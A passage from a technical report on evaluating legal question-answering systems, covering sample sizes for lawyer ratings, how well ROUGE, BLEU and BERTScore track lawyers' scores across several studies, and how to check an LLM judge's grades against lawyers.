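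The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, the usual significance level. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, which statisticians call its power. Yao and colleagues don't report σ. With an assumed value of 0.9, a difference of 0.30 needs

n = 7.84 × 0.81 / 0.09 ≈ 70

| True difference | Questions needed | Gap of this size in the LSIM study |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 20 | Accuracy, LSIM over the plain model |
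| 0.30 | 70 | Accuracy, LSIM over ordinary retrieval |
| 0.12 | 440 | Specificity, LSIM over ordinary retrieval |
| 0.10 | 635 | None |
| 0.02 | 15,900 | Specificity, ordinary retrieval over the plain model |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions, because the difference is squared. The last row would require nearly the whole Justia collection, or about 25 times the test set. Even with a smaller σ of 0.6, detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 7,000 questions.

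The formula treats the three lawyers as fixed, so it tests only whether the same three people would favour the same system on more questions of this kind, not whether other lawyers would. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, simulated rating studies in which raters also differed in strictness and in how they responded to each system. Under conditions typical of most of their data, three raters and 100 items were too few to reliably detect a true difference smaller than a fifth of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, that is 0.8 points, more than any gap in the LSIM study. Their estimates come from ratings of other kinds of text, so the threshold for lawyers may differ, but their suggested remedy, more raters per item as well as more items, still applies.

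### What the study leaves out

The study doesn't give the number of questions the lawyers rated, either in the main text or in the appendices. It also reports no measure of agreement between the lawyers and no standard errors or confidence intervals for their scores. It doesn't indicate whether the three lawyers saw the original lawyer's reply while rating, or where they practise, although the questions come from different American states. The overlap scores are averages over three runs of each system, but the study doesn't specify which run's answers the lawyers read.

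The averages narrow down the number of questions. If three lawyers each gave whole-number scores to n answers, the average must be a whole number divided by 3n. With 20 questions, the average of the 60 scores could round to 4.40 or 4.42 but never to 4.41, the usefulness score for ordinary retrieval. Repeating this check for all nine averages leaves 17, 25, or any number from 31 upwards as the possible number of questions.

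If the lawyers rated answers to 17 or 25 questions, the rise in specificity from 4.33 to 4.35 would amount to one extra point from one lawyer for one answer. Covering all 648 test questions would have required each lawyer to rate 1,944 answers from the three systems, which would take 324 hours at ten minutes per answer, so a sample seems more likely.

The next table shows how much the conclusions depend on the missing number. It again assumes a standard deviation of 0.9.

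| Questions rated | 95% margin of error for a gap | Gaps larger than the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | ±0.46 | LSIM over the plain model on accuracy |
| 25 | ±0.37 | The same, and LSIM over the plain model on usefulness |
| 100 | ±0.18 | All gaps in accuracy, and LSIM over both others on usefulness |
| 648 | ±0.07 | All except the 0.02 in specificity |

These three lawyers therefore probably found LSIM more accurate than LLaMA-3-8B alone, however many questions they rated. It is less certain that LSIM beats ordinary retrieval, and supporting that claim would take a sample closer to 100 questions. No sample from this test set could establish the gap of 0.02.

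Such omissions are common. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in which people rated long texts written by models. They counted an item as reported even if a paper mentioned it only briefly. Even so, 15% of the papers left out the sample size, only 46% reported agreement between raters, and 9% gave a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval. None used a power calculation to choose its sample size. Among papers that gave the number of raters, the median was three.

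### Better advice or a closer resemblance to forum replies

LSIM and ordinary retrieval both supply the language model with replies from the same forum as the reference answers. The model may copy the length, tone and vocabulary of those replies, which would raise its overlap scores even if its legal advice didn't improve.

Some of the results fit this explanation. BM25, an old search method that looks for shared words, raises LLaMA-3-8B's ROUGE-1 from 11.56 to 13.34, a gain more than a third as large as LSIM's. The nine other ordinary retrieval methods in the study score between 13.13 and 13.82. Having some forum replies in the prompt evidently mattered more than which of these methods found them.

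Comparing ROUGE-1 with METEOR also suggests that answer length may have changed. If answers stayed the same length but shared more words with the references, both scores would rise by roughly the same percentage. From the plain model to ordinary retrieval, ROUGE-1 rises by 20% and METEOR by only 9%, which suggests that the answers became shorter. From ordinary retrieval to LSIM, the rises are 18% and 13%, so length probably explains less of the second step. With GPT-4o the pattern reverses, so LSIM's answers were probably longer than those with ordinary retrieval. This is a rough inference from averages, and counting the words in each answer would measure length directly.

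Forum style alone can hardly explain the other results. All the retrieval systems put forum replies in the prompt, yet LSIM scores well above the rest. Its ROUGE-1 falls from 16.30 to 14.18 without the chain of facts and rules, and to 13.83, about the level of ordinary retrieval, without the information from the question's wording. LSIM may lead because its training rewards it for predicting the points in lawyers' replies. That may well improve the advice, but it also prepares LSIM for a test that measures how closely answers resemble such replies, an advantage the ordinary retrieval methods don't have.

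LSIM's answer to the question about the friend accused of touching a child shows both effects. LSIM found an earlier question about a similar accusation, in which the lawyer had advised the user to keep their mouth shut, hire "a competent attorney" and have no contact with the girl. LLaMA-2-13B then wrote LSIM's answer, which recommends a competent attorney, silence and no contact with the accuser. The answer reuses the lawyer's advice as well as a phrase, and the plain model's generic answer lacked that advice.

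The ROUGE-1 scores don't reflect the improvement. Both answers are just under 100 words long. Without stemming, the generic answer scores 0.24 and LSIM's scores 0.23. LSIM's answer gains matches on "silent" and "allegations", but loses the match on "lawyer" because it copied "attorney" from the retrieved reply. Its advice to avoid contact doesn't raise the score because the reference answer doesn't include that advice. With stemming, both answers score 0.26. This is only one example, but Yao and colleagues chose it to illustrate LSIM's advantage.

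The team could help separate style from substance by putting three forum replies to unrelated questions in the prompt. If ROUGE-1 rose as much as it does with BM25, the gain from BM25 would come mostly from the style of the replies, since their advice would be irrelevant. Lawyers could then rate the resulting answers to test whether the style alone also raises their ratings.

### What to report

The law professor Daniel Ho complains in Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) that people know surprisingly little about how well legal AI systems perform and what mistakes they make. Better reporting would help, and other fields have checklists to borrow from. In medicine, Huo and colleagues (2025) consulted 531 people to develop CHART, a 12-item guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice. The *CHART Checklist* covers the number and characteristics of the evaluators,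 whether they knew which chatbot they were assessing, and how the researchers set the sample size. Belz and Thomson's *HEDS 3.0* (2024) is a longer form for language technology in general, which they recommend completing before the experiment begins.

A report on lawyers' ratings of legal answers should state at least:

- how many questions the lawyers rated, how the team selected them, and why that number was enough
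- the exact models, prompts and retrieval behind the rated answers, with dates
- how many lawyers rated each answer, their experience and jurisdiction, and any ties to the research team
- the wording of the criteria and scale, and what else the lawyers could see, such as a reference answer
- how the team hid the systems' names and ordered the answers
- the agreement between lawyers on each criterion, before any discussion
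- the differences between systems, with confidence intervals
- the average length of each system's answers and of the reference answers
- where the reference answers came from, and the software and settings for each metric
- where readers can find the answers and each lawyer's individual scores, without the lawyers' names

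## How closely the automatic scores follow lawyers' ratings

The LSIM study covers only three systems and reports only averages, so it can't show whether an overlap metric gives the better of two answers a higher score. Four other teams have correlated overlap metrics with human scores for individual legal answers. The correlations range from about 0.1, which is nearly useless, to about 0.7.

| Task | What the human score measures | Answers | ROUGE | BLEU | Another metric |
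|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, private set | Correctness | About 860 | 0.13 | 0.09 | BERTScore 0.16 |
| Contracts, public set | Correctness | 170 | 0.17 | 0.16 | BERTScore 0.13 |
| American law | Required points and supported statements | 100 | 0.11 | 0.12 | None |
| American law | Overall grade | 224 | 0.34 | 0.20 | None |
| Korean statutes | Legal soundness | Not stated | 0.32 | 0.52 | Word-level F1 0.61 |
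| German exam cases | Mean of three blind marks | 45 | 0.68 | 0.70 | METEOR 0.72 |

All the figures are Pearson correlations. ROUGE means ROUGE-L here, except in the German study, which doesn't specify the version. The contract answers come from a 2024 model and the newest German ones from spring 2026, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

One way to read these numbers is to imagine drawing two answers at random and picking the one with the higher metric score. If both sets of scores roughly follow a normal curve, the chance that the human raters also scored it higher is

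P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

At r = 0.13, the answer lawyers rated higher would also get the higher automatic score 54% of the time, barely better than chance. This rises to 61% at 0.34, 71% at 0.61 and 76% at 0.72, the best result in the table.

### Contracts and American law

Enguehard and colleagues used two sets of questions and answers about contracts. The private set has about 1,000 questions on nine types of contract, from leases to shareholders' agreements, with reference answers by subject experts. The study's p-values imply that the correlations used about 860 answers. The public set has the 150 answers from the comparison of marking formats and the 20 wrong or partly wrong answers the team wrote. Legal experts scored each answer for correctness and for relevance, which here also takes account of omissions.

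| Metric | Private set, correctness | Private set, relevance | Public set, correctness | Public set, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.139 | 0.095 | 0.167 | 0.210 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.128 | 0.133 | 0.203 | 0.229 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.131 | 0.107 | 0.170 | 0.193 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.090 | 0.105 | 0.158 | 0.248 |
| BERTScore | 0.164 | 0.174 | 0.128 | 0.055 |

All but two of these twenty correlations are statistically significant, which suggests that they aren't zero but doesn't show that they are strong. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation in the experts' scores. BERTScore did best of the five metrics on the private set and worst on the public one, where neither of its correlations is significant.

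The team also rounded each metric score down to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and counted how often it equalled the expert's score. For correctness on the private set, ROUGE matched the expert on 1% to 2% of the answers. Giving every answer full marks would have matched on roughly 90%, because nearly all of them were correct. ROUGE rarely matches because an answer scores 1 only if it repeats the reference answer. A ROUGE score therefore can't be read as a grade, and a pass mark such as 0.5 is meaningless until someone has checked it against answers that lawyers have rated.

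On American law, Yu and colleagues had four experts, each with at least ten years in practice or teaching, rate answers in two ways. They gave all 224 of GPT-4o's answers an overall grade from 0 to 4. For 20 of the questions, they also checked the answers of five models point by point. With P for the share of an answer's statements that were accurate and relevant, and R for the share of the required points that it covered, the combined score is

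F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

This formula gives recall more weight than precision. ROUGE-L correlated at 0.34 with the overall grades but at only 0.11 with F2, a result that chance could easily produce with 100 answers. (The study's table of correlations lists 244 overall grades instead of 224, presumably a misprint.)

The gap between 0.34 and 0.11 is about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce. If the gap is real, the mix of models may partly explain it. The overall grades cover only GPT-4o's answers, which are probably similar in length and style. The other set includes answers from five models, and differences in how they write can change ROUGE scores even when legal quality is the same. The grades a language model gave to whole answers also matched F2 less closely than they matched the overall grades, so the drop isn't specific to ROUGE.

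### Korean statutes and German exams

The questions in *KoBLEX* ask how Korean statutes apply to a short scenario, and the reference answers average 30 words. Two groups of annotators scored models' answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which model wrote each one. *KoBLEX* calls them in-house annotators and doesn't describe them as lawyers, so its correlations are weaker evidence about lawyers' ratings than the others in this section.

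Word-level F1 had the highest correlation, at 0.61. It is almost the same calculation as ROUGE-1, except that it counts each distinct word once. Two of the study's examples, translated into English, show that it can give a correct answer and a poor one almost the same score. One question asks what effect a settlement has once the court records it. The reference is "same effect as a final judgment", and the model's answer contains exactly these words after a long opening clause. The other asks which documents a small business needs to have a purchase confirmed for tax purposes, and which purchases qualify. The model's answer leaves out the supporting documents and the minimum value of 50,000 won, and gives the wrong conditions instead. The study's language-model grader gave the first answer 10 out of 10 and the second 2.5. Their word-level F1 scores, calculated on the translations, are 0.40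 and 0.38. The correct answer scores low because its reference is only six words long.

ROUGE-L reached 0.32 on the same ratings. This drop from word-level F1 is larger than one would expect, since ROUGE-L differs mainly by taking word order into account. Korean's fairly free word order may explain some of the drop, and the software may explain more. With its default settings, Google's ROUGE package would compare little more than the article numbers and prison terms in Korean answers. The software explanation is a conjecture, since the account of the ratings doesn't name a package.

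Agreement was strongest for the 45 German exam solutions of Nagl and colleagues, and it was similar for solutions by people and by models. ROUGE correlated with the mean human mark at 0.67 for people's solutions and 0.68 for models', and METEOR at 0.71 and 0.78. With 45 solutions, a correlation of 0.68 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.81. This interval is wide, but it lies well above the one for ROUGE-L on the public contract questions, about 0.02 to 0.31, so the difference between the two studies' results is unlikely to be due to chance.

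The team calculated BERTScore only for the 15 solutions written by models, where it reached 0.59. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR did better on the same 15, but with so few solutions the order could easily change. MoverScore, which measures how far the word vectors of one text would have to move to match those of the other, reached 0.85 on 22 solutions. A similarity score based on one vector per text reached only 0.32 on the same 22. The results therefore favour scores based on shared words over BERTScore and whole-text vectors, but not over every method that uses vectors.

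Solution length accounts for some of the agreement. Appendix H reports that controlling for length weakened the correlations of BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR with the human marks but did not remove them. It doesn't give the adjusted figures, which would be hard to interpret anyway. A solution that skips a step of the analysis is both shorter and worse, so controlling for length also removes some of the effect of quality.

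The reviewers also marked answers with a rubric built around the reference solution. Nagl and colleagues point out that when graders work this way, any competent grader's marks should correlate somewhat with similarity to the reference. A metric might follow lawyers' ratings less closely if the lawyers judged answers from the law alone.

### Ranking whole systems

None of these studies has human ratings for enough systems to test how well a metric ranks them. The available evidence uses language models as graders, so it shows whether two automatic methods agree and relates only indirectly to lawyers' ratings.

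Nagl and colleagues ranked twelve systems on their 15 new exam cases by average marks from a language-model judge. The Spearman correlation with this ranking was 0.88 for ROUGE, 0.85 for MoverScore, 0.83 for BERTScore, 0.69 for BLEU and 0.63 for METEOR. On the 581 published cases, BERTScore had the highest correlation, at 0.97. BERTScore was worse than ROUGE at telling individual solutions apart but about as good or better at ranking systems. The team concludes that a leaderboard built on a strong metric would keep the broad tiers but order the middle systems differently from the judge.

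Ranking the twelve systems simply by the average length of their solutions, as reported in the same study, gives a correlation with the judge's ranking of 0.63 on the new cases and 0.71 on the published ones. METEOR did no better than this on the new cases. BERTScore's correlation of 0.97 is far higher, but it may not be based on the whole text of each solution. If the team used the standard German model, its 510-token limit cut off much of the text, since the systems averaged between 699 and 2,796 words on these cases.

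The Colombian benchmark has the same problem with length. Its published averages give a Spearman correlation of about 0.68 between BERTScore and correctness as graded by language models, and 0.78 between average answer length and correctness. BERTScore's worst mistakes are on Qwen3 235B and Qwen2.5 72B, which share third place by BERTScore but come eleventh and twelfth by correctness. Manrique and colleagues conclude from BERTScore's narrow range, 0.699 to 0.717, that it has little power to distinguish their fifteen models. A metric with a narrow range can still rank systems correctly, but a buyer who looked only at BERTScore would have to choose between models on gaps as small as 0.709 to 0.712, which can easily be noise.

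In April 2026, *Beyond Case Law* tested five models on 876 real questions about Korean fire-safety rules, using the fire agency's official replies as references. Each model answered once from memory, once with five documents from a search, and once with the correct legal texts. GPT-4o, one of the five models, graded the answers as correct or incorrect. Two of the researchers, who were not legal specialists, checked its grades. The table shows how the scores changed when models had the correct texts instead of relying on memory alone, with the metrics multiplied by 100.

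| Model | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Graded correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.6 → 26.5 | 59.7 → 66.3 | 25% → 59% |
| Exaone3.5-7.8B | 24.7 → 38.5 | 55.6 → 61.6 | 14% → 47% |
| HyperCLOVA-1.5B | 20.1 → 25.7 | 62.9 → 64.8 | 7% → 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.3 → 39.0 | 55.9 → 59.7 | 11% → 18% |
| Exaone3.5-2.4B | 27.1 → 37.1 | 55.3 → 60.1 | 7% → 14% |

When given the right texts, Exaone3.5-7.8B gained almost 14 points of ROUGE-L, but more than half of its answers were still wrong. Qwen3-8B had a slightly higher ROUGE-L but less than half as many correct answers as Exaone3.5-7.8B. GPT-4o, the best model by the grades, ranked fourth of five by ROUGE-L. Across the five models in this condition, the Spearman correlation with the grades is −0.30 for ROUGE-L and 0.80 for BERTScore. Five models are too few to establish either correlation, but the difference is consistent with BERTScore's good results on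 the German cases.

The metrics look much better when compared along the rows. For all five models, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and the share of correct answers rose when the model used search results instead of memory, and rose again when it was given the correct texts. Ordering the three versions at random would match the order by correct answers for all five models about once in 7,800 tries. The sizes of the changes are less informative. HyperCLOVA's ROUGE-L rose by only 0.3 points when the model received search results, while its share of correct answers nearly tripled.

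### Why the results differ

Enguehard and colleagues had very few wrong answers, and a metric can't separate right from wrong if there is almost nothing wrong to find. A simple model gives the size of this effect. Let p be the share of correct answers, and d the gap between the average metric scores of correct and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations. Then

r = d√[p(1 − p)] / √[1 + d²p(1 − p)]

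With d = 1, the correlation is 0.45 if half the answers are correct, 0.29 if 90% are, and 0.21 if 95% are. Working backwards, ROUGE-1's correlation of 0.14 on the private contract questions would rise to about 0.23 in a balanced set if 90% of the original answers were correct, or 0.31 if 95% were. The shortage of wrong answers therefore lowers the correlation, but correcting for it still leaves ROUGE far below its result on the German exams. The metrics' correlations with the relevance scores were also no higher than about 0.25, even though those scores varied widely, with only 48.2% of the answers rated fully relevant.

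Noisy ratings are another possible cause, particularly for relevance, on which two lawyers agreed for only about half of the answers. But noise lowers every method's correlation, and some methods did well on the same ratings. One language-model grader reached 0.78 with the American experts' F2 scores, and another reached 0.70 with the correctness scores on the public contract questions, which suggests that the ratings are reliable enough to allow correlations at least that high. ROUGE-L's correlations of 0.11 and 0.17 are far lower, so noise can't be the main reason for them. On the private contract questions, no method got above 0.26 for correctness, and noise and the shortage of wrong answers may both have contributed.

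Nagl and colleagues attribute the success of word-overlap scores to the fixed form of German exam writing. Good solutions repeat much of the reference solution's wording because they cite the same sections and follow the same four steps. Their short doctrinal questions allow a partial test of this explanation, since the answers don't need the four steps. The table shows how the automatic scores correlate with the language-model judge's scores for individual answers written by models. It uses no human marks.

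| Metric | 15 new exam cases | 581 published exam cases | 531 doctrinal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| METEOR | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| BERTScore | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| MoverScore | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Every metric does worse on the doctrinal questions, as the explanation predicts. But these answers also differ in length, averaging roughly 50 to 170 words, and each has to decide yes or no. A wrong decision was the most common serious error, and an answer with the wrong decision can differ from a correct one by only one word. A fixed form isn't necessary for a good correlation, because the short Korean answers had no fixed form and word-level F1 still reached a correlation of 0.61.

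This judge also gave solutions with high overlap less credit than the human graders did. The difference between its marks and the human marks correlated at −0.54 with BLEU, −0.44 with ROUGE and −0.43 with METEOR. The team takes this as evidence that the judge is not biased towards text that resembles the reference. These correlations could also arise if the judge used a narrower range of marks than the graders, since it would then mark the best solutions too low, and those tend to have the highest overlap.

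The quality of the reference answers explains little of why agreement between automatic scores and lawyers' ratings differs across studies. Attorney editors wrote the American references and subject experts wrote the contract references, yet agreement was weakest for these two sets. Agreement was better for the Korean set, where GPT-4o drafted the references and experts revised them quickly.

A small number of systems can't explain why the correlations for single answers differ either, because those correlations are calculated across answers rather than systems. But having so few fire-safety models does limit what we can conclude from them about rankings, as it did with LSIM.

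Overlap metrics seem to work when a legal mistake changes the words in the answer. The German systems worked without search, and many weaker solutions were well formed but argued from the wrong statutory provisions. Such a solution cites other sections and defines other terms, so it shares fewer words with the reference. Many of the Korean systems had to find the provisions themselves, and even the best found exactly the right set for only 27% of the questions. Their mistakes would often have changed the words too.

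For the contract questions, the model receives the right document, and correct and wrong answers both draw on its wording. In one contract in the public set, the parties made the agreement on 24 August 1995, but the licence begins on 1 August 1995. An answer that confuses the two dates differs from a correct one by a single number. The five models that answered the American questions also received the same retrieved documents as each other. Qwen3-8B's results on fire safety look like an extreme case, since its answers used much of the right language but seldom reached the right result.

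No team has tested this explanation directly, and one result counts against it. When the five fire-safety models answered from memory, ROUGE-L ranked them even less accurately than when they had the correct texts, with a Spearman correlation of −0.60. GPT-4o gave the most correct answers but had the lowest ROUGE-L score. Differences in length and style between models may have outweighed differences in legal vocabulary. To test the explanation properly, researchers could ask the same models the same questions with and without the governing text, have lawyers rate both sets of answers blind, and compare how well the metric correlates with those ratings within each model.

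### When to trust a metric's ranking

The next table gives working rules based on these results. The rules are provisional because the evidence on systems comes from language-model graders and each row draws on only one or two studies.

| Conditions | Ranking systems | Ranking single answers |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model, with the same questions, settings and similar answer lengths | Yes, for the direction of a change | No |
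| Many systems of very different ability, writing long answers in a fixed form without a source text | Yes, for broad tiers | Only as a first sort |
| Short answers whose wording a statute largely determines | Not yet tested against lawyers | Only as a first sort |
| Different models with the same contract or statute in the prompt | Not with ROUGE, perhaps with BERTScore | No |
| Systems of similar quality | No | No |
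| Nearly all answers correct, or answers that turn on yes or no, a date or an amount | No | No |
| Systems whose answers differ greatly in length | Only if the metric clearly beats a word count | No |

A first sort means deciding which answers lawyers should read first. If the correlation is around 0.7, bad answers will be more common among those with the lowest overlap scores, so lawyers who start there will find problems sooner. But some bad answers will have high scores, so lawyers should also read a random sample of the high-scoring answers, and nobody should send an answer to a client just because it scored high.

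The row on systems of similar quality has a "no" for ranking systems because Deutsch and colleagues found that, for summaries, ROUGE's agreement with people almost disappeared when systems had similar scores. This matters a great deal in practice, because a firm usually has to choose between two or three good products and can dismiss the bad ones without a metric.

A team that wants to rely on a metric outside these conditions can measure how well it correlates with lawyers' ratings on the team's own questions. Lawyers would rate perhaps 100 answers, deliberately including bad ones, and the team would compare the metric's scores with those ratings and with answer length. With 100 answers, a true correlation of 0.5 will usually come out between about 0.34 and 0.63, which is precise enough to distinguish a useful metric from a useless one. The result applies only to similar questions and models.

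### What the metrics do well

Overlap metrics are cheap and exactly repeatable, and they apply the same standard to every answer. Lawyers are better at detecting legal errors, but their ratings have none of these properties.

These advantages count most in regression testing, which means checking that a change to a system has not made it worse. The team keeps the questions, references and settings fixed, and scores the answers before and after the change. Suppose there are 500 questions, and the change in ROUGE-L on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.10. The 95% margin of error for the average change is

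1.96 × 0.10 / √500 ≈ 0.009

A drop of 0.03 in the average score would be noticeable on the day of the change, while two lawyers would each need more than two full-time weeks to rate both sets of answers at ten minutes per answer. Models may word the same answer differently each time, so the team should first run the unchanged system twice to see how much the average varies.

The fire-safety results support this use, since the metrics moved in the right direction for all five models. But those changes were large, from giving the models no legal text to giving them exactly the right one, and a small edit to a prompt is a harder test. A score may drop because the search tool stopped finding the right statutes, or only because the new prompt added headings and a longer introduction. A lawyer can usually tell which by reading the twenty or thirty answers whose scores fell the most.

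A metric becomes much less useful in this role once developers start adjusting the system to raise it. The quickest way to raise a ROUGE score is to copy the length and phrasing of the references, and the correlations above come mostly from systems whose developers had no incentive to do so. It is better to use the score as a warning of problems than as a target for the team.

An unchanged score is weaker evidence than a drop, because a wrong deadline barely affects the average. The team can cover the most dangerous cases with little effort by listing the deadline, amount or section number that each answer must contain and having a program search for it. This check is also crude and will flag a correct deadline that is worded differently, but a person can dismiss that false alarm in seconds.

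## Using a language model as grader and checking it against lawyers

A team with thousands of answers and only a few weeks of lawyers' time can have a language model, called an LLM judge, grade them all. Unlike an overlap metric, an LLM judge can give full credit to a correct answer that shares almost no words with the reference, and it can detect that "still" reverses the meaning of a sentence. But it can be wrong about the law, or grade much more strictly or leniently than a lawyer. So the team has lawyers grade a sample of the answers and compares their scores with the model's.

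Someone first drafts a rubric for each question from the reference answer, and a lawyer corrects it. The language model used as grader then receives the question, the reference answer, the rubric and one answer at a time, without the name of the system that wrote it. The model and its prompt stay fixed throughout, because a new version may grade differently.

The lawyers grade a stratified sample that covers every area of law, level of difficulty and system. They get exactly the same text as the judge, but not its scores. The sample has to include answers that the judge scored low, so that the lawyers can find any it wrongly rejected.

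The team then measures how well the judge agrees with the lawyers on single answers and on the ranking of the systems. It also measures the judge's offset, the average difference between its scores and the lawyers'. A judge can rank the systems perfectly and still badly understate how many answers are good enough to use, so the team has to correct for the offset before publishing that number.

Some studies don't report how the model's grades compare with lawyers' grades. Karimi and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to grade Persian answers but report no such comparison. It gave Gemma 3 with search an average of 2.54 out of 5 for practical usefulness, and a reader can't tell whether a lawyer would have given it 2 or 3.5.

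### The Colombian benchmark

In a study of Colombian law published in October 2026, Manrique and colleagues compared a language model's grades with lawyers' grades and reported where the comparison went badly. They had fifteen models answer 737 free-text questions without web search. The models ranged from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to much weaker ones such as Amazon's Nova Lite, and the best of them are now behind the leading models.

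GLM 5.2 and GPT-4.1 scored all 11,055 answers for correctness from 0 to 1, mainly by comparing each answer's factual statements with those in the expert's reference answer, and the team averaged the two scores. Scores varied widely among the answers from each model tested, and across all the models 39.2% of answers scored below 0.3.

GPT-5.4 graded the answers to 350 of the questions in more detail. It first split each reference answer into separate ideas and marked the essential ones, so that every model was measured against the same list. For each model's answer, it recorded which ideas were present or contradicted, classified the citations, and scored legal adequacy from 1 to 5.

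A legal expert then blind-scored 323 of the answers GPT-5.4 had graded, while two students looked up every statute and ruling those answers cited.

| | GPT-5.4 as judge | Human team |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (1–5) | 2.32 | 2.85 |
| Answers useful to a practising lawyer | 8.8% | 41.8% |

The language model and the lawyers agreed fairly well on single answers, with a weighted kappa of 0.635 and 83% of scores within one point of each other. They also ranked the fifteen models similarly (ρ = 0.88). With fifteen models, the 95% confidence interval for ρ is roughly 0.66 to 0.96. The models also differed widely in ability, which made them easier to rank.

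But a grader that ranks systems well can evidently still misstate how many of their answers a lawyer could use. The human team found about 135 of the 323 answers useful, while the judge found about 28 useful. Manrique and colleagues report that the judge missed roughly four in five of the answers the humans found useful. Anyone who relied on the judge to decide whether these models were worth using would have been badly misled.

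Adding the missing half point to every score would not fully repair this. When the judge gave a 1, the humans also gave a 1 in 89% of cases, and its 5s held up in 90%, so most of the difference lies in the middle of the scale. It is better to look up what the lawyers gave, on average, to answers with each judge score. For a yes-or-no rating such as usefulness, the correction is

corrected share = u × a + (1 − u) × b

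where u is the share of answers that the judge calls useful, a is the share of those that the lawyers also find useful, and b is the share of the judge's rejected answers that the lawyers find useful. The Colombian figures imply that a is about 0.96 and b about 0.37. If the judge called 12% of a new batch useful, the corrected share would be 0.12 × 0.96 + 0.88 × 0.37, or 44%. Nearly three-quarters of that estimate comes from answers that the judge rejected, so it is only as good as the lawyers' sample of them.

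The human scores also have a weakness, because one expert gave them. The half-point gap could therefore reflect a strict judge, a lenient expert or both. Hufeld's graders differed from one another by far more than that, relative to their scale. The experts also checked only GPT-5.4's grades, not the correctness scores for all 11,055 answers. The link between the two is indirect. GPT-5.4 and the other pair of judges ranked the models almost identically (ρ = 0.97) but agreed only moderately on single answers (0.56).

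### Relevancy and citations

The judges also scored all 11,055 answers for relevancy, meaning how directly each one addressed its question. Relevancy is close to what lawyers rate as specificity, and the models did well on it, averaging between 0.73 and 0.82. Relevancy and correctness were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.08 across all the answers and an average of 0.10 within single models. Qwen2.5 72B had the highest relevancy of the fifteen models and one of the lower correctness scores. A firm that blocked answers with low relevancy would therefore stop very few of the wrong ones.

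GPT-5.4 also classified 5,140 citations that included an identifying number. It rated 53.2% as correct. Another 45.2% pointed to a real provision or ruling that did not support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to one that did not exist. Checking only whether the cited provision or ruling exists would miss nearly all the incorrect citations.

The judge was most reliable at flagging wrong or invented citations. Its flags matched the human team's findings in 91% of the answers that cited something, and it never flagged a correct citation. The disagreements must then have been bad citations that the judge missed, so the true share of correct citations may be below 53.2%.

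### Splitting an answer into criteria

Yu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, grade AI answers on American law with a method they call DeCE. Claude turns the required part of the reference answer into criteria and checks which of them the AI answer meets, which gives recall. It then lists the statements in the AI answer and checks whether the reference supports each one, which gives precision.

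Experts reviewed all 979 criteria that the judge had written for the 224 questions. They reworded 117 (11.95%), rejected 7 and added 20. One criterion required an answer to cite either of two Massachusetts cases, and the experts changed it to also accept any other relevant case that establishes the same principle.

DeCE's combined score correlated at 0.78 with the experts' combined score on 100 answers, compared with 0.35 when the same model gave each answer a single grade from 0 to 4. However, the experts in this comparison had graded criterion by criterion, as DeCE does. When they instead gave GPT-4o's answers a single overall grade, the single-grade judge correlated with them at 0.59 and DeCE at 0.46. A judge seems to agree best with lawyers who grade in the same format, so a team that cares most about practical usefulness should ask both the judge and the lawyers to rate it directly.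 The criteria are still useful for showing what an answer left out.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median recall of about 1 but a median precision of about 0.42. True statements missing from the reference answer also lower precision, so this score doesn't mean that most of its statements were wrong.

LeMAJ, Enguehard and colleagues' method of tagging each statement, can work without a reference answer because the judge is given the contract. The correlation between its correctness scores and the lawyers' was 0.26 on the private contract questions and 0.70 on the public ones. The first figure is low partly because few of the private answers were wrong. The judge's rounded score equalled the lawyers' on 95% of the private answers, but this is less impressive than it sounds for the same reason.

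The grading procedure made a large difference. Two ready-made graders from the software package DeepEval, using the same Claude model, reached no more than 0.08 on either set.

### Could the judge replace a reviewer?

In the German exam study, Nagl and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini as the main judge. Its marks correlated with the average mark from three blind reviewers at 0.76 on the 30 solutions people wrote, with or without AI, and at 0.64 on the 15 that models wrote. Correlation doesn't show whether the model could replace a reviewer, so they also ran a test that Calderon, Reichart and Dror published in 2025.

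The test sets one reviewer aside and records, for each solution, whether that reviewer's mark or the judge's is closer to the marks of the remaining reviewers. The judge wins against that reviewer if the data show that it is closer nearly as often, with an allowance of 15 percentage points because a judge is much cheaper than a person. The test repeats this for every reviewer, and the judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

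GPT-5.4-mini won against three of the five reviewers on the human-written solutions, enough to pass, and against none on the model-written ones. The failure matters more, since most legal evaluations consist entirely of model-written answers. But this result rests on only seven to eleven solutions per reviewer. The judge did at least as well as one reviewer on six of nine solutions, which was still not enough for the test to count as a win. It did at least as well as another on only one of eleven, which looks like a real weakness. The pass is also uncertain, because with five reviewers the 95% interval for the share of wins runs from 0.15 to 0.95.

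The judges for *LEXam*, the Swiss exam collection, passed the same test without any allowance. For each of three legal experts, the judges' combined score was closer than the expert's own score to the other two's average on 34 to 37 of 50 answers. The experts agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.49. When experts differ this much, a grader that stays near the middle of their scores will often be closer to the others' average than an individual expert is, so passing shows that the judges' marks are conventional, but not necessarily that they are right.

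Nagl and colleagues compared six judges. The table shows how far each judge's marks were above or below the reviewers' on a 100-point scale, and what share of the twelve systems' solutions it passed before and after correcting for that difference.

| Judge | Offset, human-written | Offset, model-written | Pass rate | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
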